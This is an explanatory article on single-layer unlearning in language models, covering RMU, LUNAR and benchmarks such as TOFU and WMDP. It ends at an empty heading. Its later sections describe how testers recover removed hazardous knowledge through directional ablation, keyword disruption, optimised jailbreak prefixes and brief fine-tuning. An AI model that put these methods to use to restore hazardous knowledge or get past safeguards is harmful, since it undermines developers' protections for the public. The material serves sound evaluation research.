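# Single-layer and multi-layer unlearning in language models, and how well each resists recovery

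## What is unlearning, and what does it mean to edit one layer?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen part of its training data. In a language model, that part may be a person's address, a novel, or a body of knowledge about viruses. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model's behaviour must stay the same. Utility is how well the model still performs on everything else. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and many unlearning methods act at one of them. Later tests have often recovered the forgotten material, which raises the question of whether an edit spread over many layers would resist recovery better.

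Part of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, lets people request the deletion of their personal data, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists it among the main reasons for the research. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. A model trained on web text may answer questions about them, and they may want their data removed from it. Copyright holders have a similar complaint, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles.

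Another reason for unlearning is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but an adversarial prompt (a "jailbreak") can get around a refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning is safer because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks, but this argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

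### The yardstick, and three benchmarks

In principle, a developer can honour a deletion request by removing the data and retraining the model from scratch. This is too expensive to be practical for a large model, so retraining serves mostly as a definition of success. Ren and colleagues write *p\** for the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set and *pᵤ* for that of the unlearned model. Unlearning then means finding the *pᵤ* that minimises the distance *D*(*pᵤ*, *p\**). This distance compares only outputs, so a model could match *p\** on every question an evaluator asks and still hold the facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

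Researchers can make this comparison on small synthetic datasets. They fine-tune (briefly train further) one copy of a model on the whole dataset and another, the oracle model, on the retain set alone. In an experiment in *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the oracle still predicted 61% of the answer tokens (words or pieces of words) in the forget set, which it had never seen, presumably because much of any sentence can be guessed from the rest. If an unlearned model scores far below its oracle on the forget set, the unlearning has gone too far.

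The data for that experiment came from TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each. A model is trained on all of them and must then be made to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them before this training.

In *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) objected that the fictional authors in TOFU are almost entirely unrelated to one another, whereas real facts are connected. Their alternative, PISTOL, contains synthetic sales and employment contracts between parties with random names such as Empblq LLC, and one company may sign several. These links affect unlearning. With one method on Llama2-7B, the error score for unlearning a well-connected contract was 2.2 times the score for a less connected one.

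WMDP, a benchmark from Li and colleagues, is a proxy test of hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Evaluators have no oracle to compare with here, and they treat a fall to about 25% as success while checking utility on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success because it doesn't measure what the model writes when it has no options to choose from.

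### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is useful for thinking about layers because it treats the whole network as one long sum.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, the vector has 4,096 entries, and 32 layers process it in turn. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention gathers information from the tokens up to and including the current one. The MLP is a small network that processes one token at a time and responds to patterns in its vector. The MLP's last weight matrix, the down-projection, turns those responses back into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

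Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. If *h*₆ is the vector for a token after layer 6, then

*h*₇ = *h*₆ + *A*₇ + *M*₇,

where *A*₇ is what attention contributes at layer 7 and *M*₇ what the MLP contributes. The vector at a given layer is the hidden state, and the running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the sum by a final matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the scores are therefore

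(*h*₀ + *A*₁ + *M*₁ + … + *A*₃₂ + *M*₃₂) × *W*,

with *W* for the unembedding. Every layer has its own term in the bracket, and so does the original token vector *h*₀.

The hidden state has the same shape at every layer, so one can also multiply a middle layer's hidden state by *W*, as if the network ended there, and see which token scores highest. Researchers call this the logit lens. It sometimes reveals information that the final output does not. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work in which these readings contained facts that the model was explicitly instructed not to reveal.

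### Three meanings of "single-layer"

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the behaviour the trainer wants. The loss can be computed from the hidden states at one chosen layer, the target layer, instead of from the model's final answer. Methods that do this include RMU, which pushes hidden states for hazardous text towards a random vector, and LUNAR, which redirects them towards states associated with a refusal. People who call an unlearning method single-layer usually mean that it has one target layer.

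Applying the loss at one layer can change the weights of several. A loss at layer 7 can change the weights of layers 1 to 7, which all help produce the hidden state there, but not those of later layers. The designer chooses how many of these seven to update. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update the target layer and the two before it, which saves memory. If the target is layer 7 in a 32-layer model, the weights of layers 5, 6 and 7 change and the other 29 layers stay the same. TULIP, the method of Kim and colleagues, also applies its loss at one layer for any given input, but lets the gradient reach all earlier layers. If the loss is at layer 20, up to 20 layers change. Both methods are "single-layer" in the first sense, but they can differ greatly in how many layers they change.

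Then there are the layers through which the knowledge can still travel. Ferrando and colleagues work through a toy transformer with two layers, each reduced to a single matrix, *W*₁ and *W*₂. Layer 1 turns an input *x* into *x* + *xW*₁, layer 2 does the same to the result, and the sum that reaches the unembedding is

*x* + *xW*₁ + *xW*₂ + *xW*₁*W*₂.

Each term is a path through the network. An edit to *W*₁ changes *xW*₁ and *xW*₁*W*₂ but not *x* or *xW*₂. If layer 2 could produce the unwanted answer directly from *x* before the edit, it still has the weights and the input to do so.

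Editing one layer can work because layer 2 receives only the sum *x* + *xW*₁, and a suitable new *W*₁ could cancel *x* out of that sum or add a term large enough to obscure it. Similarly, completely erasing the hidden state at layer 7 would leave layers 8 to 32 with no information to use. But training may erase it only partly, and the later layers still have the weights that used to turn what remains into an answer.

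Kim and colleagues have some evidence of how capable those later layers are. They took a Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned the TOFU authors, copied its hidden state just before it produced an answer token, and inserted that one vector into the oracle at the same layer. The oracle's accuracy rose from 0.61 to 1.00. The insertion already worked at intermediate layers, at a depth that varied widely between inputs. This is more informative than success at the last layer, where the vector is almost the answer itself. The oracle's remaining layers could decode the vector even though they had never learned anything about these authors. On this evidence, an unlearning method can leave the late layers untouched, since a model needs them to express anything, as long as the answer no longer reaches them.

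### Hidden or gone

Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by their goal. Removal methods are meant to eliminate the knowledge from the model, while suppression methods are meant only to keep it out of the output, though the model may still encode it. Researchers disagree about which methods belong in which category. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression, but Kim and colleagues describe RMU and related methods as attempts to remove the knowledge. Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, is intended to remove knowledge, but Ren and colleagues cite growing evidence that in practice it suppresses it.

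In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) put a level between the two, where an edit weakens the internal representation without erasing it. They conclude that none of the method families they reviewed achieves true forgetting, which strictly means that the edited model is equivalent to one retrained without the data.

Researchers test unlearning by trying to recover the knowledge and measuring how much returns, because a method meant to remove knowledge may not have removed it. These tests differ mainly in what access to the model they assume.

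**Prompting** needs only the ability to send text and read the reply. The tester rewords the question or wraps it in a jailbreak. Ren and colleagues report that a model unlearned by gradient ascent made up an answer to a full TOFU question but answered correctly when given only part of it. Prompting also includes repeated sampling, in which the tester draws many answers to one question and counts how often the forgotten one appears. Chatbots usually pick their tokens partly at random, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence of forgetting.

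**Reading or changing hidden states** requires access to the model's internals. Testers can read hidden states with the logit lens or with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out the right answer from the hidden state. They can change hidden states with a transplant like the one above, or with directional ablation, which removes the hidden states' component along a chosen direction. If removing a direction restores the answers, the edit had masked the knowledge.

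**Quantization** rounds the weights to fewer bits. People who run models routinely do this to save memory, so forgotten knowledge can return without anyone trying to recover it. Recovery this way requires no special prompts or further training on the forget set (*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, 2026). Four bits allow sixteen values, so every weight falls into one of sixteen bins. If a weight is in the same bin before and after unlearning, rounding removes the edit. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that the change per weight in a Llama model with eight billion weights is on the order of 10⁻⁶, while the bin width is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, some eight hundred times larger. Consistent with this, *QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights stayed in their bins at 4 bits under standard methods. Eight-bit rounding is finer, and *DurableUn* (Khan, 2026) found it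 harmless where 4-bit rounding restored forgotten content.

It is less clear how much of the unlearned knowledge returns. *QUAIL* reports recovery above 80% in some settings, while *Forgetting That Sticks* reports recovery gaps of only 0.06 to 0.07 for gradient-based methods on WMDP's biology questions. These figures come from different measures and different data, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Some edits also largely survive the rounding. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), WMDP results at 4 bits stayed close to those at full precision.

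**Fine-tuning** requires the most access, because the tester must be able to continue training the model. In a relearning test, the tester trains it briefly, often on part of the forget set, and measures how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. Fan and colleagues also include training on unrelated tasks, which can undo an edit by accident. Relearning tests can also teach the model the facts anew, so if the oracle learns them just as quickly, their return shows little about what the edit left behind.

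An edit can pass one of these tests and fail the next because each test targets a different part of the model. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of models edited with an early form of RMU, using half of the WMDP questions for training and half for evaluation, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak search failed on the edited model after 2,500 steps but succeeded on the unedited model in fewer than 50, though they tried it on just one question from each of two subjects. Although both tests suggested the knowledge was gone, later in 2024 *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* applied a fine-tuning test to the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and most of the lost accuracy came back. A probe can only find what is present in the current hidden states, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights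 and so can restore access to knowledge that the edit had only cut off.

Which methods hold up best depends even on the kind of fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods and found that those that push the model's outputs away from the original (gradient ascent and its descendants) were generally better at resisting relearning on forget data. Methods that scramble hidden states, as RMU does, held up better when the model was trained on unrelated tasks. Resistance to jailbreaks was more closely associated with resistance to relearning.

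Researchers disagree about which tests an edit should pass. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that hazardous knowledge must truly be forgotten but suppression is enough for copyrighted text. Most of the disagreement seems to come from who each group expects to try to recover the information. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model, those people can only write prompts, unless the company also offers fine-tuning. If the weights are public, anyone can run all four kinds of test.

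## How do methods that edit a single layer work?

RMU and LUNAR both act at one target layer, but a model treated with RMU writes gibberish about hazardous topics, while one treated with LUNAR politely declines to answer.

### RMU: a push towards a random vector

Li and colleagues wanted to remove whole subjects rather than a list of facts, so they trained on documents and kept the WMDP questions out of training. Their forget set for biology was a collection of PubMed research papers, including papers that the WMDP questions were based on. For cybersecurity, they used GitHub passages filtered with a language model. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also gathered ordinary biology and computing texts to use as retain data, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite unlike the forget set, because training on closely related text risked teaching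 the model the unwanted material again.

The procedure needs two copies of the model, a frozen one that supplies the old hidden states and one to train. Before training starts, RMU draws a vector *u* with random entries between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1 and keeps it fixed from then on. A chosen number *c* sets the length of the target, *c*·*u*. If *h* is a token's old hidden state at the target layer and *h′* its new one, the loss has two parts:

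*F* = average of ‖*h′* − *c*·*u*‖² over the tokens of the forget set

*R* = average of ‖*h′* − *h*‖² over the tokens of the retain set

The double bars with the square stand for squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of two vectors. *F* is zero only if every token of hazardous text has the same hidden state, whatever the token means. *R* is zero if ordinary text has exactly the hidden states it had before. Training minimises

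*L* = *F* + *α*·*R*,

where *α* sets how heavily damage to ordinary text counts. To remove both subjects, Li and colleagues alternate between a training step on biology and one on cybersecurity.

RMU updates three layers (5, 6 and 7 if the target is layer 7). Li and colleagues train only the MLPs in these layers, on the grounds that MLPs encode the model's knowledge, and their released code trains only the down-projections within those MLPs. The inputs to layer 5's down-projection therefore stay the same. A sentence about viruses activates that layer's MLP as strongly as before, but the MLP now adds a different vector to the residual stream.

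RMU's random target came out of an earlier version of the method, CUT, which pushed hidden states for hazardous text in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. When Li and colleagues varied the parts of CUT, they found that this direction contributed nothing and that the effect came from making the hidden states longer. They replaced it with a random vector of the same length and got equally good results. On Yi-34B, hidden states for the forget set grew sharply in length after about 200 training steps. Those for ordinary biology and computing texts stayed near their old length, even though RMU had not trained on these texts.

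Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such long vectors. A plausible reason is that each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before its attention and MLP process it. If a hidden state contains useful content of length 5 and a random component of length 300, rescaling shrinks the useful content to about a sixtieth of its usual size. The content is still there, but the later layers were trained to use it at its usual size.

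### What RMU removes, and what else it damages

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models from 2023. They searched from the third layer to the last for the best target layer and chose early ones. The table gives their settings and the scores before and after unlearning, in percent. Random guessing scores 25 on all three tests.

| Model | Target layer | *c* | *α* | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
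|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, fall most of the way to chance, and general knowledge scores drop by one or two points. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade conversations, no model lost more than 0.23 points. None of the three other methods that Li and colleagues ran on Zephyr came close to these results. Of the three, SCRUB lowered the biology score the most, but only to 43.8, and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43. These methods were a weak comparison, however, because SCRUB and one of the other two come from image classification, and SCRUB was already known to perform badly without most of the relevant training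 data.

The forgetting also extended beyond the published questions. While building WMDP, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its WMDP accuracy both before and after RMU. This is good evidence that RMU affects the model's knowledge of a subject and not just its response to particular sentences.

RMU affects the targeted subjects too broadly, though. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions, which cover ordinary textbook material, fell from 52.4 to 25.9, roughly chance. Its computer security score fell from 65 to 45. Scores in slightly more distant subjects fell less (college biology went from 68.1 to 63.2), and the WMDP chemistry score, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8. These drops have little effect on the overall MMLU average because virology and computer security are only a small part of the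 exam.

Li and colleagues blame the retain set, because Wikitext doesn't specify exactly which knowledge RMU should keep. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the edit itself, which moves the whole hidden state towards *c*·*u*, including the features it shares with harmless text. These explanations are compatible. A better retain set would penalise damage to textbook virology, but the edit would still have to separate hazardous text from harmless text with very similar hidden states.

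### LUNAR: a shift towards refusal

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, focused on what a model writes after unlearning. They asked Llama2-7B models for the date of a contract in PISTOL, the benchmark of synthetic contracts. The model unlearned with gradient ascent gave a wrong date without expressing uncertainty, while the one unlearned with LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date. Chat models already decline some questions, and LUNAR uses this behaviour in three steps.

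The first step compares two groups of prompts, the forget set and a set of reference prompts that the model already declines. The reference prompts can be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as imaginary countries and laws, of which Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200. They run both groups through the model and record the MLP output at a given layer. The unlearning vector is the difference between the two averages:

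*r* = (mean output for the reference prompts) − (mean output for the forget set)

The second step chooses the layer. Shen and colleagues expected middle layers to work best because the model represents more abstract features there, but they select the exact layer by the replies it produces. They convert each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and compare it with other sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. *s*₁ is the similarity to a desired reply, such as an apology for not having the information, and *s*₂ is the similarity to replies that give an irrelevant reason, such as that the request is unethical. They choose the layer with the largest *s*₁ − *s*₂. They subtract *s*₂ because harmful requests can serve as the reference, and a model shouldn't tell a user that asking about a T-shirt contract is dangerous. Simpler rules had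 worked badly. For example, when they chose layers by how likely the reply was to begin with "I", some models wrote only a string of "I"s.

The third step trains the down-projection at the chosen layer and freezes everything else. If *m* is the MLP's old output for a token and *m′* its new output, the loss is

‖*m′* − (*m* + *r*)‖ for a token in the forget set, and

‖*m′* − *m*‖ for a token in the retain set,

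averaged over each set. In the sum *h*₇ = *h*₆ + *A*₇ + *M*₇ from the previous section, a perfectly trained edit at layer 7 would add *r* to *M*₇ for forget-set text. The hidden state *h*₇ would move by *r* as well, while *h*₆ and *A*₇ would reach the later layers unchanged. Shen and colleagues deliberately change a few weights a lot rather than many weights slightly. On PISTOL their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was at least 200 times that of any rival method.

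### The closed form, and an example with numbers

A down-projection only multiplies its input by a matrix, so this training problem has an exact solution. Write *x* for the input and *D* for the matrix, so that *m* = *xD*. Stack the inputs for all forget and retain tokens as the rows of a large matrix *X*, and stack the outputs they should produce as the rows of *Y*. If the distances in the loss are squared, finding the best *D* is a least-squares problem, the same kind as fitting a line through points, and the answer is

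*D* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*.

Here *X*ᵀ is *X* with rows and columns swapped, *I* is the identity matrix, and *λ* is a small positive number that ensures the inverse exists. The computation needed for the inverse grows with the cube of the input vector's length, which is 11,008 in Llama2-7B, so Shen and colleagues use ordinary gradient training instead. They take the formula as a guarantee that training converges, but even the best available matrix may not move every forget-set token as intended or leave every retain-set token in place.

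An example with two-number vectors shows why. Suppose two forget-set prompts produce the MLP outputs (3, 1) and (5, 1), with a mean of (4, 1), and the reference prompts have a mean of (2, 4). Then

*r* = (2, 4) − (4, 1) = (−2, 3).

The first forget-set output should move from (3, 1) to (1, 4), and the second from (5, 1) to (3, 4). The output for a retain-set prompt is (2, 1) and should not change.

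Now suppose the old down-projection has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first forget-set prompt has the input (2, 1), which gives 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (3, 1), and the retain-set prompt has the input (1, 1), which gives (2, 1). Replace the rows with (−1, 3) and (3, −2). The forget-set output becomes

2 × (−1, 3) + 1 × (3, −2) = (1, 4),

as intended, and the retain-set output is

1 × (−1, 3) + 1 × (3, −2) = (2, 1),

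exactly as before. One new matrix moves one prompt and leaves the other in place because their inputs point in different directions.

The second forget-set prompt has the input (4, 1), and the new matrix sends it to (−1, 10), far from its target of (3, 4). No two-by-two matrix can satisfy all three demands. The least-squares formula, with *λ* set to zero, gives a compromise with the rows (0.43, 0.86) and (1, 1):

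| Prompt | Input | Old output | Target | Output after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 4) | (1.86, 2.71) |
| Forget 2 | (4, 1) | (5, 1) | (3, 4) | (2.71, 4.43) |
| Retain | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.43, 1.86) |

Both forget-set outputs move in roughly the right direction, but neither reaches its target, and the retain-set output moves too. A real down-projection has thousands of inputs, not two, so it can satisfy far more constraints at once. It still can't satisfy them all exactly when the forget set is large or its inputs resemble those of the retain set.

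In the example, LUNAR's targets, (1, 4) and (3, 4), are as far apart as the original outputs were, so even a perfect edit leaves whatever distinguished one forgotten fact from another in the hidden state. Forgetting then depends on the later layers responding to the shift with a refusal. RMU uses a single target for all hazardous text, so matching it exactly would erase those differences at the target layer, though training may not get that far.

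### How well LUNAR scores

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on a much smaller task than RMU's. In PISTOL the model had to forget one contract out of 20, and in TOFU one fictitious author. They measure answers with ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. An ideal model by their standard would score 0 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the Deviation Score is the distance from that ideal:

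Deviation Score = 100 × √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

On PISTOL, Llama2-7B with LUNAR scored 0.007 on the forget set and 0.922 on the retain set, which gives a combined score of 7.8 (lower is better). Almost all of the 7.8 comes from lost performance on the retain set.

| Deviation Score | Llama2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISTOL: LUNAR | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| PISTOL: best rival | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
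| PISTOL: worst rival | 54.9 | 73.5 | 54.4 |
| PISTOL: retrained model | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 |
| TOFU: LUNAR | 14.9 | 13.1 | 14.3 |
| TOFU: best rival | 15.2 | 20.2 | 25.2 |

Shen and colleagues report that LUNAR improves on baseline methods by 2.9-fold to 11.7-fold on PISTOL. The 11.7-fold figure comes from a comparison with the worst baseline on Gemma-7B, a form of gradient ascent that had hardly unlearned anything, with a forget score of 0.73. The gain over the best baseline on each model is 2.9-fold to about 4-fold. On all three models, the best baseline is DPO, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with variations of "I don't know".

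Shen and colleagues probably widened even this gap by how they tuned the rival methods. They chose each rival's learning rate to forget as much as possible while keeping the retain score above about 0.8, but a retain score of 0.8 already adds a 20-point penalty to the Deviation Score. The drop in retain score accounts for almost all of DPO's 23.4 on Gemma-7B. A lower learning rate might have achieved a better Deviation Score.

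On TOFU, LUNAR's advantage over the best rival disappears on Llama2-7B and falls to less than twofold on the other two models. Shen and colleagues attribute LUNAR's higher scores on TOFU to its refusals, which repeat words from the question. TOFU's reference answers are full sentences that contain many of the same words, so an apology for knowing nothing about an author's books still partly overlaps with the reference answer.

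A more basic problem with the Deviation Score is that the retrained model does badly on it. It scores 34.1 on Llama2-7B because its guesses share words with the true answers, so if the retrained model is the target, LUNAR overshoots it. Shen and colleagues see the retrained model's invented answers as a fault and prefer explicit refusal. This is reasonable for someone using a chatbot, but it means the Deviation Score measures how well a model withholds an answer while preserving its other answers, which is a different goal from erasure. Their refusal-quality score also favours LUNAR, since it is nearly the same as the similarity measure they use to choose the layer.

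LUNAR can also unlearn facts from a model's original training, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. When Shen and colleagues unlearned individual facts of this kind, the forget score fell to zero on all three models. Retain scores were about 0.98 on Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B and 0.86 on Gemma-7B. For these facts, questions about imaginary things worked as well as harmful requests as reference prompts. For facts learned in later fine-tuning, harmful requests worked better, because fine-tuned models are less likely to answer that they don't know something.

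### Why edit so little?

One reason to edit a single layer is that it takes less computation and memory. LUNAR trains a single matrix, which in Llama2-7B has about 45 million weights, less than 1% of the model. The full model runs only for the first two steps, and training keeps just that one layer in memory. Shen and colleagues can reduce the number of trained weights further with LoRA, which trains two small matrices in place of a large one. By their count, LUNAR with LoRA at one layer of a 32-layer model trains 1/64 as many parameters as the usual LoRA setup across all layers. Forget and retain scores on PISTOL remained good, but refusal quality on Qwen2-7B fell from 0.640 to 0.160. RMU also saves computation because its loss is calculated at an early layer, so no gradients are needed for the later ones.

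RMU takes very little computation compared with retraining, but a lot compared with an intervention that leaves the model's weights alone. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* describes methods that act on hidden states as particularly efficient and scalable. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as computationally demanding because it has to compute gradients and process both datasets. It proposes intervening instead on features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the hidden states. It also criticizes RMU as hard to interpret, since nobody can tell from the changed weights what the model has lost.

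The other reason to edit a single layer is to preserve the model's utility, although the damage can add up over repeated requests. When Shen and colleagues removed a second contract after the first, LUNAR's retain score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on Llama2-7B, from 1.00 to 0.82 on Gemma-7B and from 0.94 to 0.78 on Qwen2-7B. Gradient ascent's retain scores in the same test were below 0.25 on all three models.

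RMU remains a standard point of comparison. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on it and on Adaptive RMU, a variant that adjusts *c* to the length of the hidden states. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

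## How does knowledge come back after an edit at one layer?

Later tests largely confirmed Li and colleagues' suspicion that RMU obfuscates knowledge. An edit at one layer leaves most of the network unchanged, so the knowledge can come back in two ways. Someone with access to the model's internals can cancel the change at that layer, and the later layers then work as before. Or a different prompt, or different weights elsewhere in the network, can let the model reach the answer without triggering the edit. Testers have reported both kinds of recovery for RMU and LUNAR.

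### Cancelling the vector that RMU adds

RMU trains a model to add a long vector to the residual stream when it processes hazardous text. An informal research note from 2024 compared the hidden states of the original Zephyr-7B with those of the RMU version released by Li and colleagues, using the same hazardous prompts. The hidden states began to differ sharply at the output of layer 7, RMU's target layer, where the RMU model's hidden states also became much longer.

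The note's authors then tried to take the vector out again. They averaged each model's hidden states over the hazardous prompts and subtracted one average from the other, which gives an estimate of the direction RMU adds. Scale that direction to length 1 and call it *v*. Directional ablation replaces a hidden state *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*,

where *h*·*v* is a single number, the amount of *h* that lies along *v*. The new hidden state has no component along *v*, and everything at right angles to *v* stays the same. If hidden states have 4,096 entries, ablation removes one dimension and leaves 4,095. Because RMU had used one vector for biology and another for cybersecurity, the authors ablated both directions at once.

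With the directions removed, the model gave coherent answers to hazardous questions instead of gibberish, though these often differed from the original model's. On WMDP, ablation recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. The paper concluded that RMU has a shallow part (the added vector, which anyone with access to the hidden states can delete) and a deeper part, the accuracy loss that remained without the vector.

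Their tentative explanation for the deeper part was that some MLP neurons now write a piece of the random vector in place of something useful, and deleting the vector doesn't bring back what those neurons used to write. Their preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by ablating a separate direction at each layer instead of the same direction everywhere. On the same released RMU model, biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original Zephyr and 54.2% with the single-direction method. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, compared with 42.6% for the original. Ablating only at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU changes, fully restored biology accuracy, and ablating only at layer 7 raised it to 56.7%.

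Ablation only deletes things, so it could not have restored knowledge that had been stored only in the repurposed neurons. The loss that remained in the 2024 note therefore seems to come mostly from using one direction for all layers, at least judging by multiple-choice results.

Both experiments compared the edited model with the original. Someone who has the original doesn't need to recover anything from the edited copy, so these results are better evidence of the knowledge RMU leaves in the model than of a realistic threat. Łucki and colleagues also tried ablation with the edited model alone, comparing its hidden states for hazardous questions with those for harmless text. Biology accuracy reached 52.5% with Wikipedia as the harmless text and 54.6% with MMLU questions, so both versions recovered at least 65% of the lost accuracy. This cruder ablation also lowered the MMLU score by three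 to five points.

Reading only the hidden states would have missed all this. The logit lens picks out correct answers from layer 19 onwards in the original model, but in the RMU model even the best layer scored 31.8%, not far above chance. The long vector apparently hides the content from the logit lens just as it does from the model's later layers.

### Answering without triggering RMU

Łucki and colleagues found that RMU distinguishes hazardous text from harmless text by reacting strongly to keywords. Once it reacts to one, it distorts the hidden states of all later tokens in the prompt. When they inserted stray characters throughout the WMDP questions, the score did not change significantly. They then disrupted only the words where the hidden state after layer 7 had moved along RMU's direction. On these altered questions, the RMU model scored only 2.2 percentage points below the original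 model.

Łucki and colleagues also used a program to search for a prefix, a string of text placed before the question, that would stop the edit from taking effect. The search used six questions, and the best prefix raised biology accuracy on the whole benchmark from 29.9% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues' jailbreak search had failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues attribute that failure to the random vector, which disrupts the search as well as the answers, and they had to adapt their search to RMU. A standard search can therefore fail on a model that is still vulnerable.

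Fine-tuning gives the clearest evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on 10 examples from the biology retain set, which by definition excludes the material to be forgotten. Its accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions rose to 61.6%, a gain of about 400 correct answers. Ten harmless examples can't have taught the model that much about dangerous biology, so this test avoids the usual doubt about relearning on forget data, which is that the training itself may have taught the model the answers.

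Łucki and colleagues also ran these tests on NPO, a more stable variant of gradient ascent, and DPO, their example of ordinary safety training. Both methods train on the model's answers, not on its hidden states at one layer. The original model scores 64.4%.

| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
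| Directional ablation at every layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting 1 to 2.4% of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

RMU looks best under the logit lens and worst in every other test. In the last row, Łucki and colleagues set the weights most responsible for the lost accuracy to zero. For RMU, these were only 0.9% of the weights, and zeroing them restored more than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

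NPO held up best in all of these tests except the logit lens, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1 to 52.1, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1, so some of NPO's resistance may be general damage. Longer training, on 1,000 retain-set examples, restored the knowledge under all three methods. Still, NPO and DPO were harder to undo at a single layer. Ablation at one layer brought them to 38% at most, compared with 56.7% for RMU at layer 7.

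These percentages overstate how useful the recovered model would be to someone with bad intentions. Łucki and colleagues took whichever of the four options the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have written gibberish when answering freely. Some of the highest-scoring prefixes did not restore coherent writing. Others restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

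One of RMU's developers replied to the 2024 note that their paper had mostly considered a different threat. In that scenario, a company keeps its weights private, lets customers fine-tune the model through an API, and applies RMU after the fine-tuning. These customers can't ablate a direction or train the model after the edit. The developer also questioned whether RMU still counts as unlearning or is closer to a robust form of refusal. A later reply pointed out that the RMU paper had acknowledged, and shown experimentally, that the method is vulnerable to people with access to the weights.

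This is a fair defence against the ablation and fine-tuning results. It is weaker against the prefixes, because a prefix is text that any customer could send. But finding one required access to the model's internals, which a company that keeps its weights private doesn't give customers.

### LUNAR's own tests

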